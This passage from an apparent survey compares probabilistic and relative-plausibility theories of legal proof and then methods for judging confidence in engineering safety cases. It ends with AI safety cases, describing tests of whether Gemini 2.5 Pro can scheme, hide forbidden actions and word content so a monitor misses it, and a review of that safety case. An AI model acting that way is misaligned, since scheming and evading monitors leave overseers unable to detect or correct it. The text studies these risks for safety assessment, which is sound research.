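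A court could therefore require both that the evidence deals with each serious innocent explanation and that all the innocent explanations together are improbable. These requirements would protect Dana and the prisoner who stood aside. But if prosecutors charged all hundred prisoners on the same evidence, the court would have to acquit every one, although ninety-nine are guilty.

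## Whether comparing explanations is a form of comparing probabilities

Some critics of relative plausibility suspect that "the better explanation" just means "the more probable explanation". Several scholars who like the theory think so too, and welcome the idea because lawyers could then compare explanations without giving up the mathematics of probability.

### The civil standard as a ratio

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that lawyers made a mistake when they turned the preponderance standard into a probability above 0.5. Statisticians usually test a hypothesis against a rival, and he thinks jurors do the same with the parties' stories. Like Kaplan and Cullison, he derives his rule from the costs of mistakes. If a wrong verdict for the plaintiff is as bad as a wrong verdict for the defendant, a court that wants to minimise those costs should find for the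 plaintiff when:

Pr(plaintiff's account | E) / Pr(defendant's account | E) > 1

Here E is all the evidence. If the defendant's account is that the plaintiff's is false, the two probabilities add to 1 and the rule is the same as a threshold of one half. But Cheng thinks jurors expect a defendant to explain what did happen. When the two accounts leave other possibilities open, a plaintiff can win with a probability below one half. The evidence scholar Kevin Clermont objects that the law does not require a defendant to offer an account. Cheng answers that jurors will construct the best one they can for the defendant.

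Jurors still need a way to find the two probabilities in the ratio, so Cheng turns to Bayes' theorem. He argues that the two sides' accounts in a civil case should start out equally probable, with prior odds of 1, as Posner proposed. The posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio, so jurors only have to decide which account makes the evidence more probable.

Sullivan (2019), in *A Likelihood Story*, drops priors from every standard of proof. He imagines two cups that look the same, one holding five white marbles and one red, the other five red and one white. Somebody chooses a cup in secret, and a player draws a white marble from it. Most people guess it came from the mostly white cup, because a white marble is five times as probable from that cup (5/6 against 1/6). They don't ask how likely the person was to choose that cup.

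Sullivan thinks fact-finders should reason in the same way. Before hearing the evidence, a Bayesian juror has to decide how likely this defendant was to commit a crime or drive badly, and Sullivan fears that jurors will base their answer on prejudices about Muslims or women drivers. In his theory, the civil standard requires the evidence to be more probable on the plaintiff's account than on the defendant's, and the criminal standard requires it to be at least ten times as probable on the prosecution's account as on the defendant's.

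But ignoring the prior can lead to frequent mistakes. If the person chooses the mostly red cup nine times in ten, a player who names the white cup after drawing a white marble will be wrong about 64% of the time. Sullivan's worry about prejudice is a good reason to control which prior beliefs jurors use, but a weaker reason to ignore a fact such as how many people had keys to the theatre office.

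### A friendly amendment

In *It's all relative*, Gelbach (2019) agrees with Allen and Pardo that relative plausibility describes fact-finding well. But he calls the theory a "friendly amendment" to probabilism, because probabilists can compare hypotheses too. Wittlin thinks the theory can be understood as probabilism under the constraints of a typical trial. She adds that Allen and Pardo criticise a strictly numerical version of probabilism that assesses evidence item by item, whereas probabilists have favoured broader versions for about forty years.

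Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that relative plausibility and probabilism do not compete. He borrows David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the method it uses. A program that turns 5, 6, 1, 8, 3 into 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 is sorting numbers, whichever method it uses. In Lazic's view, relative plausibility describes the fact-finder's task, and probability theory supplies a method. He relies on Richard Cox's result that degrees of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they are numbers and meet certain consistency conditions. One such condition is that a juror who considers motive before opportunity must reach the same result as one who considers them in the opposite order. Under Cox's conditions, relative plausibility is the same as posterior odds.

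Allen and Pardo could reject the assumption that plausibility is a number. A juror who finds one account simpler and the other more complete may be unable to place them on a single scale. *Challenges for comparative fact-finding* (2019) also mentions one formal alternative to probability, a proposal to compare accounts by belief functions, which allow a person to have little belief in both a claim and its denial. The order of evidence affects real jurors, so Cox's conditions are better suited to a theory of how people should reason than of how they do. Lazic accepts this limit, but Allen and Pardo mainly want to explain how trials work.

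### Three readings of relative plausibility

Schwartz and Sober think Allen and Pardo avoid criticism by moving between three versions of their theory, and they find a problem with each.

In the mildest version of Allen and Pardo's view, plausibility is probability, and they reject only the threshold of one half. This fits their example in which the plaintiff's case has a probability of 0.4 and the defendant's has 0.2, and the plaintiff should win because her version is "twice as likely to be true". Schwartz and Sober reply that jurors may ignore the remaining 0.4 or fill the gap by guessing, as research on the story model suggests. If they ignore it, the plaintiff's share rises to two thirds, and she wins whether jurors compare the two accounts or apply the threshold. The two rules therefore differ only if jurors keep the remaining 0.4 in mind and still choose between the two accounts, and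 Allen and Pardo have no evidence that jurors do this. Allen and Pardo also consider it unfair to make a plaintiff disprove explanations that nobody has presented. But some of those explanations might favour her, and if the favourable ones make up more than a quarter of the remaining 0.4, her claim is more likely true than not.

Another possibility is that jurors judge the probability of a whole claim but not of its elements. Most probabilists would agree if this only means that jurors don't calculate a figure for each element. But it is hard to see why jurors would be unable to judge an element's probability at all, since an element, like a whole claim, can have several parts. For example, the florist proves carelessness by showing that the engineer left the valve nearly closed and that a competent engineer would have checked it.

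In the most radical version of Allen and Pardo's view, plausibility is not probability and has its own rules, which they would then have to state. Schwartz and Sober ask whether two claims together can be more plausible than either alone, which is impossible for probabilities. They also dispute Allen and Pardo's remark that numerical probabilities are meaningless without something more behind them. They compare such probabilities to the numbers on a television's volume control, which are somewhat arbitrary, but 60 is still much louder than 20.

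The mildest version is the easiest to defend, but it makes Allen and Pardo probabilists with an unusual decision rule. The radical version would be a rival to probabilism if someone developed it in detail.

### Nance, Di Bello and the rejoinder

Nance objects that Allen and Pardo treat the question of how people draw conclusions from evidence and the question of how strong a case must be before a party wins as one. A juror could compare explanations, decide that the evidence favours the florist by at least three to one, and then apply a threshold from decision theory. Nance accepts relative plausibility as an answer to the first question and, with qualifications, decision theory as an answer to the second. He also accuses Allen and Pardo of a double standard, because they count agreement with legal practice in favour of their own theory but tend to dismiss it when probabilists claim it for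 theirs.

Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, points out that probabilists can choose among several decision rules. A rule may set a fixed threshold or compare the two sides, and it may apply to whole accounts or to separate claims. A rule that compares the probabilities of whole accounts avoids most of Allen and Pardo's criticisms and closely resembles their own rule. Allen and Pardo accept that the more plausible account should also be more probable, and Di Bello expects them to accept the converse. He therefore treats their criteria for plausibility as practical shortcuts and probability as the underlying standard of rationality.

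Allen and Pardo deny that their theory collapses into probabilism. They say people judge which account is better by its coherence, coverage and simplicity, and that the axioms of probability don't help with this. In their rejoinder to the commentaries, they add that the theory is about the whole process of proof, including how parties present evidence and how trial and appeal judges divide their work. A formula that gives the same verdicts would therefore explain only part of what they want to explain. *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (Allen and Pardo, 2023) still describes a paradigm shift away from probability theory.

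Their reply defends the theory's usefulness well, but they also call plausibility a "proxy" for probability, which is a large concession. A doctor may judge a fever by touching the patient's forehead, but a thermometer shows whether the doctor was right. If plausibility is a proxy in this sense, a criterion such as simplicity is good only if simpler accounts are more often true.

### One account against two

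The decision rules can give different verdicts on the same probabilities. Suppose the florist's jury is sure that the valve's position ruined her flowers, and only three accounts remain: the engineer carelessly left the valve nearly closed (0.40), it slipped shut by itself without any carelessness (0.35), or one of the florist's employees turned it (0.25).

| Rule | Comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|
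| Threshold of one half | 0.40 against 0.50 | Engineer |
| Each defence account separately | 0.40 against 0.35, then against 0.25 | Florist |
| Both defence accounts together | 0.40 against 0.60 | Engineer |

Anyone who wants fewer mistakes should prefer the first or third rule, because in a hundred such cases, verdicts for the florist would be wrong about sixty times and verdicts for the engineer about forty.

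Using likelihoods changes the result again, because grouping accounts adds their probabilities but averages their likelihoods. If the three accounts were equally probable before the evidence, the evidence favours the florist's account over the two defence accounts together by 0.40 to 0.30. The florist would then win under Sullivan's rule even if the jury grouped the defence accounts, although her claim is probably false.

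Cheng allows a defendant to group accounts that deny the same legal element, but not accounts that deny different ones. Both of the engineer's accounts deny that he was careless, so he can group them and win. But suppose the account with a probability of 0.25 was that he had been careless and a plant disease had killed the flowers anyway. That account denies causation, so the jury would have to consider it separately, and the florist would win even though the probabilities are the same. Cheng's reason is that the law is meant to have jurors settle on one account of the truth. He admits that if trials exist to maximise social welfare, judging each story in isolation is almost certainly not the best method.

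Because Allen and Pardo let a party argue in the alternative, the engineer wins if he argues both explanations, but he loses if he argues only that the valve slipped and no juror thinks of the employee. Allowing alternatives makes the theory more accurate but less distinctive. A defendant who could add every possible alternative would be arguing only that the plaintiff's account is false, which would bring back the threshold of one half.

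Di Bello suggests keeping that threshold but counting only the possibilities the parties have left open. People do something similar when they say that one of the tickets in a lottery is certain to win, ignoring the chance that a natural disaster will stop the draw. Under his rule, the florist's 0.40 is not enough to win, because the three accounts cover everything in dispute. In Allen and Pardo's example, the plaintiff could win if both sides agreed to set aside everything except their own accounts. His rule seems the best of the proposals because it respects the parties' choice of what to argue about and does not penalise a defendant for having two good answers. Somebody must still decide which possibilities the parties have really set aside.

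The example also weakens Lazic's claim that the theories can't compete, because a threshold of one half and a separate comparison produce opposite verdicts from the same probabilities. Two sorting methods, by contrast, produce the same list.

### Bare statistical evidence

In Cheng's version of the blue-bus case, a bus forces a driver off a dark road, and she sues the company that owns 80% of the town's blue buses. With a threshold of one half, that share should be enough for her to win, but courts generally reject such claims. Cheng quotes *Howard v. Wal-Mart* (1998), in which a federal appeal court asked whether a jury may find for a plaintiff who has only a statistic when the defendant offers no evidence. The court replied, "The law's answer is 'no.'" Another federal court wrote in 2001 that Massachusetts courts had found "naked statistical proof" insufficient to support a verdict.

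Cheng believes his rule explains this. Whichever company's bus was involved, the driver would have seen a blue bus and the company would have had 80% of the market. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and she loses. He says the same about L. Jonathan Cohen's hypothetical rodeo, where 1,000 people watch but only 499 have paid. If the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random, the probability that he did not pay is 0.501, but the likelihood ratio is 1. It would still be 1 if 999 of the spectators had not paid. A witness who saw him climb over the wall would raise it well above 1. Cheng thinks this also explains why courts accept epidemiological studies, since a well-conducted study is unlikely to find a raised risk from a harmless substance.

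But these results come from setting the prior odds to 1, not from comparing the parties' accounts. A Bayesian would use the company's market share to set prior odds of 4 to 1, and the driver would then win under Cheng's original ratio. Cheng accepts that ignoring such base rates makes verdicts less accurate, and illustrates this with a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.41, but a juror who started with even odds would put it at 0.80. Cheng plausibly explains what courts do, but his explanation gives them little reason to keep doing it.

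The implications of relative plausibility are less clear. "The defendant's bus did it" and "another company's bus did it" explain equally well what the driver saw. If market share counts as background knowledge, the first account fits better and the driver wins. If it doesn't, the accounts are tied and she loses because she has the burden of proof. Allen and Pardo can't easily say the accounts are tied if the more probable account is always the more plausible one. They could say that some accounts differ in probability but can't be ranked by plausibility, a possibility Di Bello considers. Cases that rest on bare statistics would be a natural example.

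Much of the courts' reluctance may be about missing evidence, as Tribe suggested. A driver who relies on market share alone may not have asked for timetables, drivers' records or repair bills. To test this, we can suppose that she looked for all of them but a fire had destroyed every company's records. If people became willing to find for her, their objection was mainly that she hadn't looked for the evidence. Some of the objection would probably remain, though, because the blurred recording of the hundred prisoners troubles people even when there is nothing more to find. If the numbers count as background knowledge, someone who compares explanations needs an extra rule to acquit the prisoner, just as a probabilist does.

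### What would separate the two views

Simon's complaint that Allen and Pardo offer no testable hypotheses applies to much of this debate. Existing research doesn't settle the debate because, as Schwartz and Sober point out, jurors who prefer coherent stories may still be judging how probable those stories are.

Researchers could give mock jurors the florist's case, with evidence chosen to make the three accounts about as probable as in the example, and ask each juror for a verdict and the probability of each account. If many jurors found for the florist while saying that her claim was probably false, that would be strong evidence that jurors don't decide by a threshold of one half. If jurors changed sides when the engineer's lawyer argued both accounts instead of one, the researchers would need to check whether the probabilities those jurors gave had changed too. Repeating the experiment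 with defence accounts that deny different elements could test Cheng's rule about grouping.

Even a clear result against the threshold would not show whether jurors were comparing probabilities or something else. To show that plausibility is not probability, researchers would need cases in which people reliably rank accounts in an order that no probabilities could produce. For example, they might find that jurors consider a story more plausible when it includes a vivid detail, although adding a detail can't make a story more probable. That would support the radical version of relative plausibility as a description of how jurors reason. It would also be awkward for Allen and Pardo, who accept that the more plausible account should be the more probable one.

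A philosophical argument could separate the views without an experiment if it showed that a reasonable juror may reject one of Cox's conditions. The most promising one to reject is that any two accounts can be ranked, even if only as equal. Allen and Pardo would then need to explain what a court should do when neither account is better and the two are not equally good. The court could simply find for the defendant, but the burden of proof would then decide many more cases than it does when only exact ties count.

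## How engineers judge confidence in a safety case

Engineers have a dispute much like the legal one between calculating probabilities and comparing explanations. Some judge a safety case by listing reasons to doubt it and trying to remove them, while others calculate a probability that its conclusion is true. One recent proposal is to try to remove the doubts first and then calculate the probability.

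### Claims, subclaims and evidence

Suppose a company has built a pump that feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The main claim of its safety case is that the pump is safe to use on hospital wards. Two subclaims support it: the pump will not give an overdose, and it will not push air into the vein. Each subclaim may rest on further subclaims, and the lowest ones rest on evidence such as test records.

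The two subclaims support the main claim only if overdoses and air are the only serious hazards. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call a condition like this a sideclaim. They record it separately because such conditions are often the main source of doubt about an argument.

They also separate claims about what was measured from the claims about safety that the measurements are meant to support. For example, a reviewer could accept that a pump delivered within 2% of the set dose in 500 tests, but reject the claim that it will not give an overdose on a ward.

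### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater can attack a claim, its evidence, or the step between them.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A nurse recorded an overdose after a power cut |
| Undermining | The evidence | The scale that weighed the test doses was faulty |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The engineers tested with water, but wards also use thicker fluids |

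If the nurse's record is right, the claim is false. The faulty scale and the thicker fluids only leave the claim without support, so the pump may still be safe.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the defeaters they can think of and gain confidence by removing them. For example, they could repeat the tests with a checked scale or with thicker fluids. Each answer can raise new defeaters, such as a doubt about who checked the scale, much as van Koppen and Mackor's questions about a piece of evidence can go on indefinitely.

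Engineers judge confidence in a safety case mainly to counter confirmation bias. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note that people who write safety cases tend to favour arguments and evidence for what they already believe, and that this has contributed to severe accidents. Baron Alderson warned jurors about a similar temptation in 1838.

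Goodenough and colleagues, who developed eliminative argumentation, proposed a simple score, the number of defeaters removed out of the number listed. If the company removes nine of its ten defeaters, it scores "nine out of ten", which is not a probability of 0.9. Diemert and colleagues point out that the method does not define how much confidence should grow when engineers remove a defeater.

That is a serious limitation, because the one defeater left in a score of nine out of ten could be a label that fades or a pump that doubles the dose after a power cut. The company could also raise its score to thirteen out of fourteen by splitting one removed defeater into five. A careless team that thought of only two defeaters and removed both would score two out of two.

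Engineers also disagree about how removing a defeater should affect confidence in an argument. Some think it only restores the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt, while others think that finding and answering the doubt should raise confidence above that level. The second view seems right if the reviewers searched hard enough that they would have found a real fault if there were one, just as an unknown culprit becomes less likely when a thorough police investigation finds no other suspect.

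### Putting a number on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a probability within a claim from confidence in the claim. The company might claim that fewer than one treatment in ten million will cause a fatal overdose. Its confidence is the probability that this claim is true. They give a formula for combining the two, where P is the probability that the safety argument is correct:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

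Suppose a safety case claims a risk of one in 10 million. Reviewers are 99% confident in the argument, and think the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the claimed figure. Most of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong, just as the chance of a laboratory mix-up can matter more than the rarity of a DNA profile.

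To calculate confidence in a main claim, reviewers have to combine their confidence in the subclaims. The simplest method is to multiply:

confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Here c₁ to cₙ are the confidences in the n subclaims. This is correct if the claim requires all the subclaims to be true and they are independent. A more cautious method does not assume independence. It defines doubt as 1 minus confidence and adds the doubts:

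doubt about the claim = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ (or 1, if the sum is greater)

Both methods give very low confidence for large arguments. With 100 subclaims at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 37%, and adding up the doubts leaves no confidence. Lawyers call this the conjunction problem. It is worse in engineering because an industrial safety case can have about 500 elements.

Other methods use belief functions, which divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. These always add up to 1. In the version that Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use, r successes and s failures usually give:

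belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In an example from Herd and colleagues, software that looks for traffic cones found 2,334 and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. If the software had found 22 cones and missed one, its success rate would also have been about 96%, but the uncertainty would have been 0.08, a hundred times as large. The formula accounts only for the number of observations. The test data might also be poor, so Herd and colleagues use judgement to add more uncertainty. Their method also updates the figures while the system is in use. Confidence grows slowly when the system performs well and falls immediately when it doesn't.

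Engineers can also turn a safety argument into a Bayesian network, which can represent subclaims that depend on each other.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Most of the publications supported their method with an example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then altered it to see whether the answer remained believable. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

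| Change to the safety case | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 85% to 0.1% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| The evidence about one of 21 hazards proves worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Records show that one of 21 hazards occurs far too often | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| Engineers describe nine well-controlled hazards as one | 1.85 | 1.25 |

The first row comes from a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. A reviewer who almost completely distrusts the list of hazards should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The network gave that figure because of the probabilities chosen for it, which Zhao and colleagues had called very arbitrary. With those probabilities, even certainty that the list was incomplete would have lowered confidence in safety by only 3.6 percentage points.

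The next two rows come from a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which uses belief functions and averages the results across hazards. Because of the averaging, one bad subclaim can go unnoticed among twenty well-supported ones. By the standard Ayoub and colleagues seemed to apply, the safety case was acceptable in all three situations, even when operating records showed a hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed.

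The last row is from a method by Yamamoto that scores claims from −2 to 2. There were ten hazards, and the only evidence about one of them was an engineer's opinion that it probably wasn't under control. Describing the other nine as a single hazard changed nothing about the system or the evidence, but it gave the tenth much more weight in the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby restate this criticism with simpler numbers. If reviewers are 95% confident in one subclaim and 50% confident in another, the average is 72.5%. If the company splits the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. A company could therefore make its safety case look better just by splitting its strong subclaims into more parts.

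Graydon and Holloway also criticised a method by Cyra and Górski for the opposite fault. The method does something like multiplying the confidence in each part, so small doubts about each of twenty hazards become a large doubt about the whole system. This is less clearly a mistake, because if each hazard has an independent 5% chance of being out of control, the chance that at least one is out of control is 64%. Confidence in a claim that the company has dealt with every hazard should then be low, and an average would hide this.

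A counterexample shows only that a method can go wrong. But Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose a method, and they found very little experimental evidence that such methods work. In one study, 31 master's students judged short arguments. The results of Cyra and Górski's method differed from the students' judgements by about one step on a verbal scale, which was about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set up the method, so agreement with them was weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

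Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests for a method of calculating confidence. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Two acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results. Across many systems, those with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test is the most important but the hardest, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

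### Removing defeaters before assigning probabilities

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for safety cases, answers the counterexamples by letting reviewers assign probabilities only after they have checked the argument itself. Reviewers first look for defeaters, and the company must either remove each one or knowingly accept it as a residual doubt. They then check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that its subclaims are true and together guarantee the claim above them. No credible new information should be able to change this assessment.

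The company may accept a residual doubt only if the combined risk from all doubts of the same kind is negligible. For example, an automatic check of the pump's software might produce warnings that engineers have to review by hand, and the engineers could make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby say ten such warnings might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

Under these rules, reviewers would reject a bad subclaim before anybody averaged it with twenty good ones. They would also reject a list of hazards if they had only 0.1% confidence in the sideclaim that it is complete. If they continued anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply that confidence by their confidence in the subclaims. With Zhao and colleagues' figure of 90% for the subclaims, the result would be 0.09% instead of 86.4%. With the original 85% confidence in the list, it would be 76.5%.

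This answer is convincing for the extreme examples, but less so for those in between. A reviewer who is 80% confident that the list is complete still has to decide whether to treat the sideclaim as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no general percentage for doing so. Reviewers therefore make much of the safety decision before the calculation begins. Allen and Pardo's criminal rule has a similar gap, because a verdict can depend on whether jurors consider an innocent explanation plausible.

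Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to help with smaller decisions. Reviewers can use them to find the weakest of several acceptable subclaims, to compare two arguments, or to decide where more testing would be worthwhile. The numbers can also help a company decide how much less evidence it needs for less dangerous parts of a system.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that using numbers can do harm. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on calculations that underestimated the risk. Describing risk in words can be dangerous too. They cite David Spiegelhalter's account of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. English jurors also differ in how they understand "sure".

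### Diverse and partitioned subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts, but in December 2025 they withdrew that recommendation for general use. To see why, suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Testing makes them 95% confident, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, makes them 90% confident.

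| Method | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5% |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) | 85% |
| New rule for diverse subclaims | 1 − (0.05 × 0.10) | 99.5% |

With either of the old methods, adding the static analysis lowers confidence from 95% to about 85%, even though the analysis is further evidence for the same claim. The new rule multiplies the doubts instead. It treats testing and static analysis as diverse ways of removing concerns, so a concern remains only if neither removes it.

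The new rule assumes that the two methods fail independently. If static analysis removes only concerns that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95%. The assumption matters most when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% under the new rule, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap. The barman and the cloakroom attendant posed the same problem, because the second witness added little if she was repeating the first.

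Bloomfield and Rushby use a sideclaim to handle doubts about independence. If engineers are 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough, overall confidence is 0.90 × 99.5%, or just under 90%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so their approach seems too strict here. Even if the two methods turned out not to be independent, the engineers would still have the test results, so overall confidence should be between 95% and 99.5%.

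Partitioned subclaims cover separate situations, such as different hazards or operating conditions. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby use an average weighted by each situation's share of the risk. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, a second alone for 30%, and all other cases, including both hazards together, for 10%. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is:

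0.60 × 90% + 0.30 × 95% + 0.10 × 80% = 90.5%

They then multiply by their confidence that the three parts are separate and complete. At 99%, this gives 89.6%.

They dismiss the example of the split subclaim as contrived, because subclaims usually divide naturally and dividing them differently would change confidence in each part. Weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk is a better answer. If the stronger subclaim accounts for half the risk, its ten parts share that half, and the result stays at 72.5% however finely the company divides it. But someone has to choose the weights, and a company could still raise its result by giving too little weight to the hazard it understands least.

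The average is also suitable only for some claims. It estimates how likely the system is to cope with whichever situation arises. The probability that the company has dealt with all three parts is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%, if doubts about them are independent. Reviewers therefore need to be clear about which claim they are assessing.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply probabilities only for steps that must all succeed in order. For example, if air enters the pump's tube, a sensor has to detect it and a valve then has to close. If the sensor detects the air 95% of the time and the valve then closes 90% of the time, the patient is protected about 86% of the time.

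### Testing whether the evidence discriminates

Before using any of these formulas, reviewers need to know how good the evidence at the bottom of the argument is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a confirmation measure, which shows how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. They give as an example a measure by I. J. Good:

log (Pr(E | C) / Pr(E | not C))

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, where C is the claim and E is the evidence. It is zero when the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. An expert thought this was true of the particle in Barry George's pocket.

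One of their Bayesian networks shows why a high posterior probability is not enough. It models a program, the specification of what the program should do, and the test oracle, which decides whether the program has passed a test. A correct program passes 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the program is correct is 99.5%, but the network's assumptions already imply a probability of about 98.5% before testing. The likelihood ratio is only about 3, so most of the confidence comes from the prior.

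The network also helps to locate the weakness. The oracle is based on the same specification as the program, so a mistake in the specification can affect both. If engineers first ensure that the specification is easy to test against, the chance that an incorrect program passes falls from 33% to 13%, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in this example were "plucked from the air". They consider the relationships more important than the exact values, which is also how many legal probabilists defend Bayesian networks.

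Once reviewers accept that the evidence is discriminating enough, they use the posterior probability as their confidence in the claim it supports. So the prior still affects their confidence, even though the confirmation measure leaves it out.

### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases in industries such as car-making, aviation, defence and rail. The interviewees had an average of 16 years of experience in this work.

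| Method | Number who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Calculated confidence for a real system | 2 |

The interviewees came from the researchers' professional contacts, so the figures may not represent the whole profession. Even so, far more of them used review than calculation, and most of those who had not calculated confidence for a real system knew that methods for doing so existed.

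Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of the calculations, and only one was clearly positive. Some doubted that the results were trustworthy, or that anybody could reliably turn a judgement about evidence into a number. Others worried about how to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. It was also unclear how a company should decide whether a calculated confidence of, for example, 0.82 is high enough, or whether to do more work to reach 0.87. The amount of work was another obstacle, since some methods need several numbers for each element of the argument.

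People who had used defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, mostly found them valuable. One organisation had produced a safety case for every release of its product, and when it first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had missed. About 12 were difficult to fix. This is only one person's account, but it is evidence that looking for defeaters can find real faults, which the calculations had not been shown to do.

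One participant thought engineers relied too heavily on review, and some reviewers check spelling and notation without examining the reasoning. Five participants described a more demanding kind of review, in which the reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the subclaims support the claim above them.

Defeaters can also make a safety case look more thorough than it is. Engineers can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, so the case may appear to have survived many objections when only the wording has changed. Some participants were reluctant to leave answered defeaters in the final document, because readers who did not know the method might take them for admissions of fault. Participants also said they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for new defeaters.

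## Judging safety arguments for AI by probability or by rival accounts

Safety engineers have tried both approaches on AI. A 2025 study calculated how much confidence a safety case would need in each of its parts. A 2026 review looked for defeaters and rival accounts in an AI company's published safety case, and the reviewers chose not to give probabilities.

### What 95% confidence requires

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a published template for a safety case about cyber misuse. The template is an inability argument, meaning that the system counts as safe because it can't do the harmful thing. But nobody can test a system for kinds of attack that haven't been invented, so the template adds a plan for taking the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack.

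Under this plan, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, the developer must update the safety case within five more, and staff must then take the system offline within another day. Barrett and colleagues gave each step two probabilities, one for the claim given its evidence and one for the condition that makes the evidence relevant. A seventh probability was for the condition that the three steps together are enough. They used illustrative figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims given their evidence. Multiplying the probabilities gave an overall confidence of about 20%, while adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero.

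They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven probabilities have the same value p, the two formulas give:

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Either way, each part needs a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, given the gaps in people's understanding of the most advanced AI systems. The plan is also only a small part of the full safety case, and doubts about the rest would lower the overall confidence further.

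Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both formulas, no longer recommend them for general use, but that makes little difference to this example. They revisited it in December 2025 and found that multiplying was exactly right for the three steps, because each step depends on the success of the ones before it. Their new method also multiplies by the confidence in each condition, so it would still require about 99.3%.

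A developer could do better by changing the argument, for example by adding a second monitoring system that fails independently of the first.

The developer would still need a source for the numbers. Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, but with language models in place of the experts. Outsiders could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. But language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would add little, like the cloakroom attendant's agreement with the barman.

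### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm inside the company, a scheming system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
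- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of both.

In one stealth test, the model had to do something forbidden and hide the evidence. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. In most of the situational awareness tests, the model could complete its task only by realising that it had to change a configuration file.

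DeepMind's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the paper's main claim was that the model "could not" cause it. Someone who put the probability of harm at 1% might accept the abstract's description and reject the main claim.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield helped to create. Bloomfield is also one of the review's authors, so its favourable assessment of the method is not independent.

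The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for deployment, which is demanding for a research paper.

For each claim, they considered whether the test results would be more expected if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they gave their answers in words.

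| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
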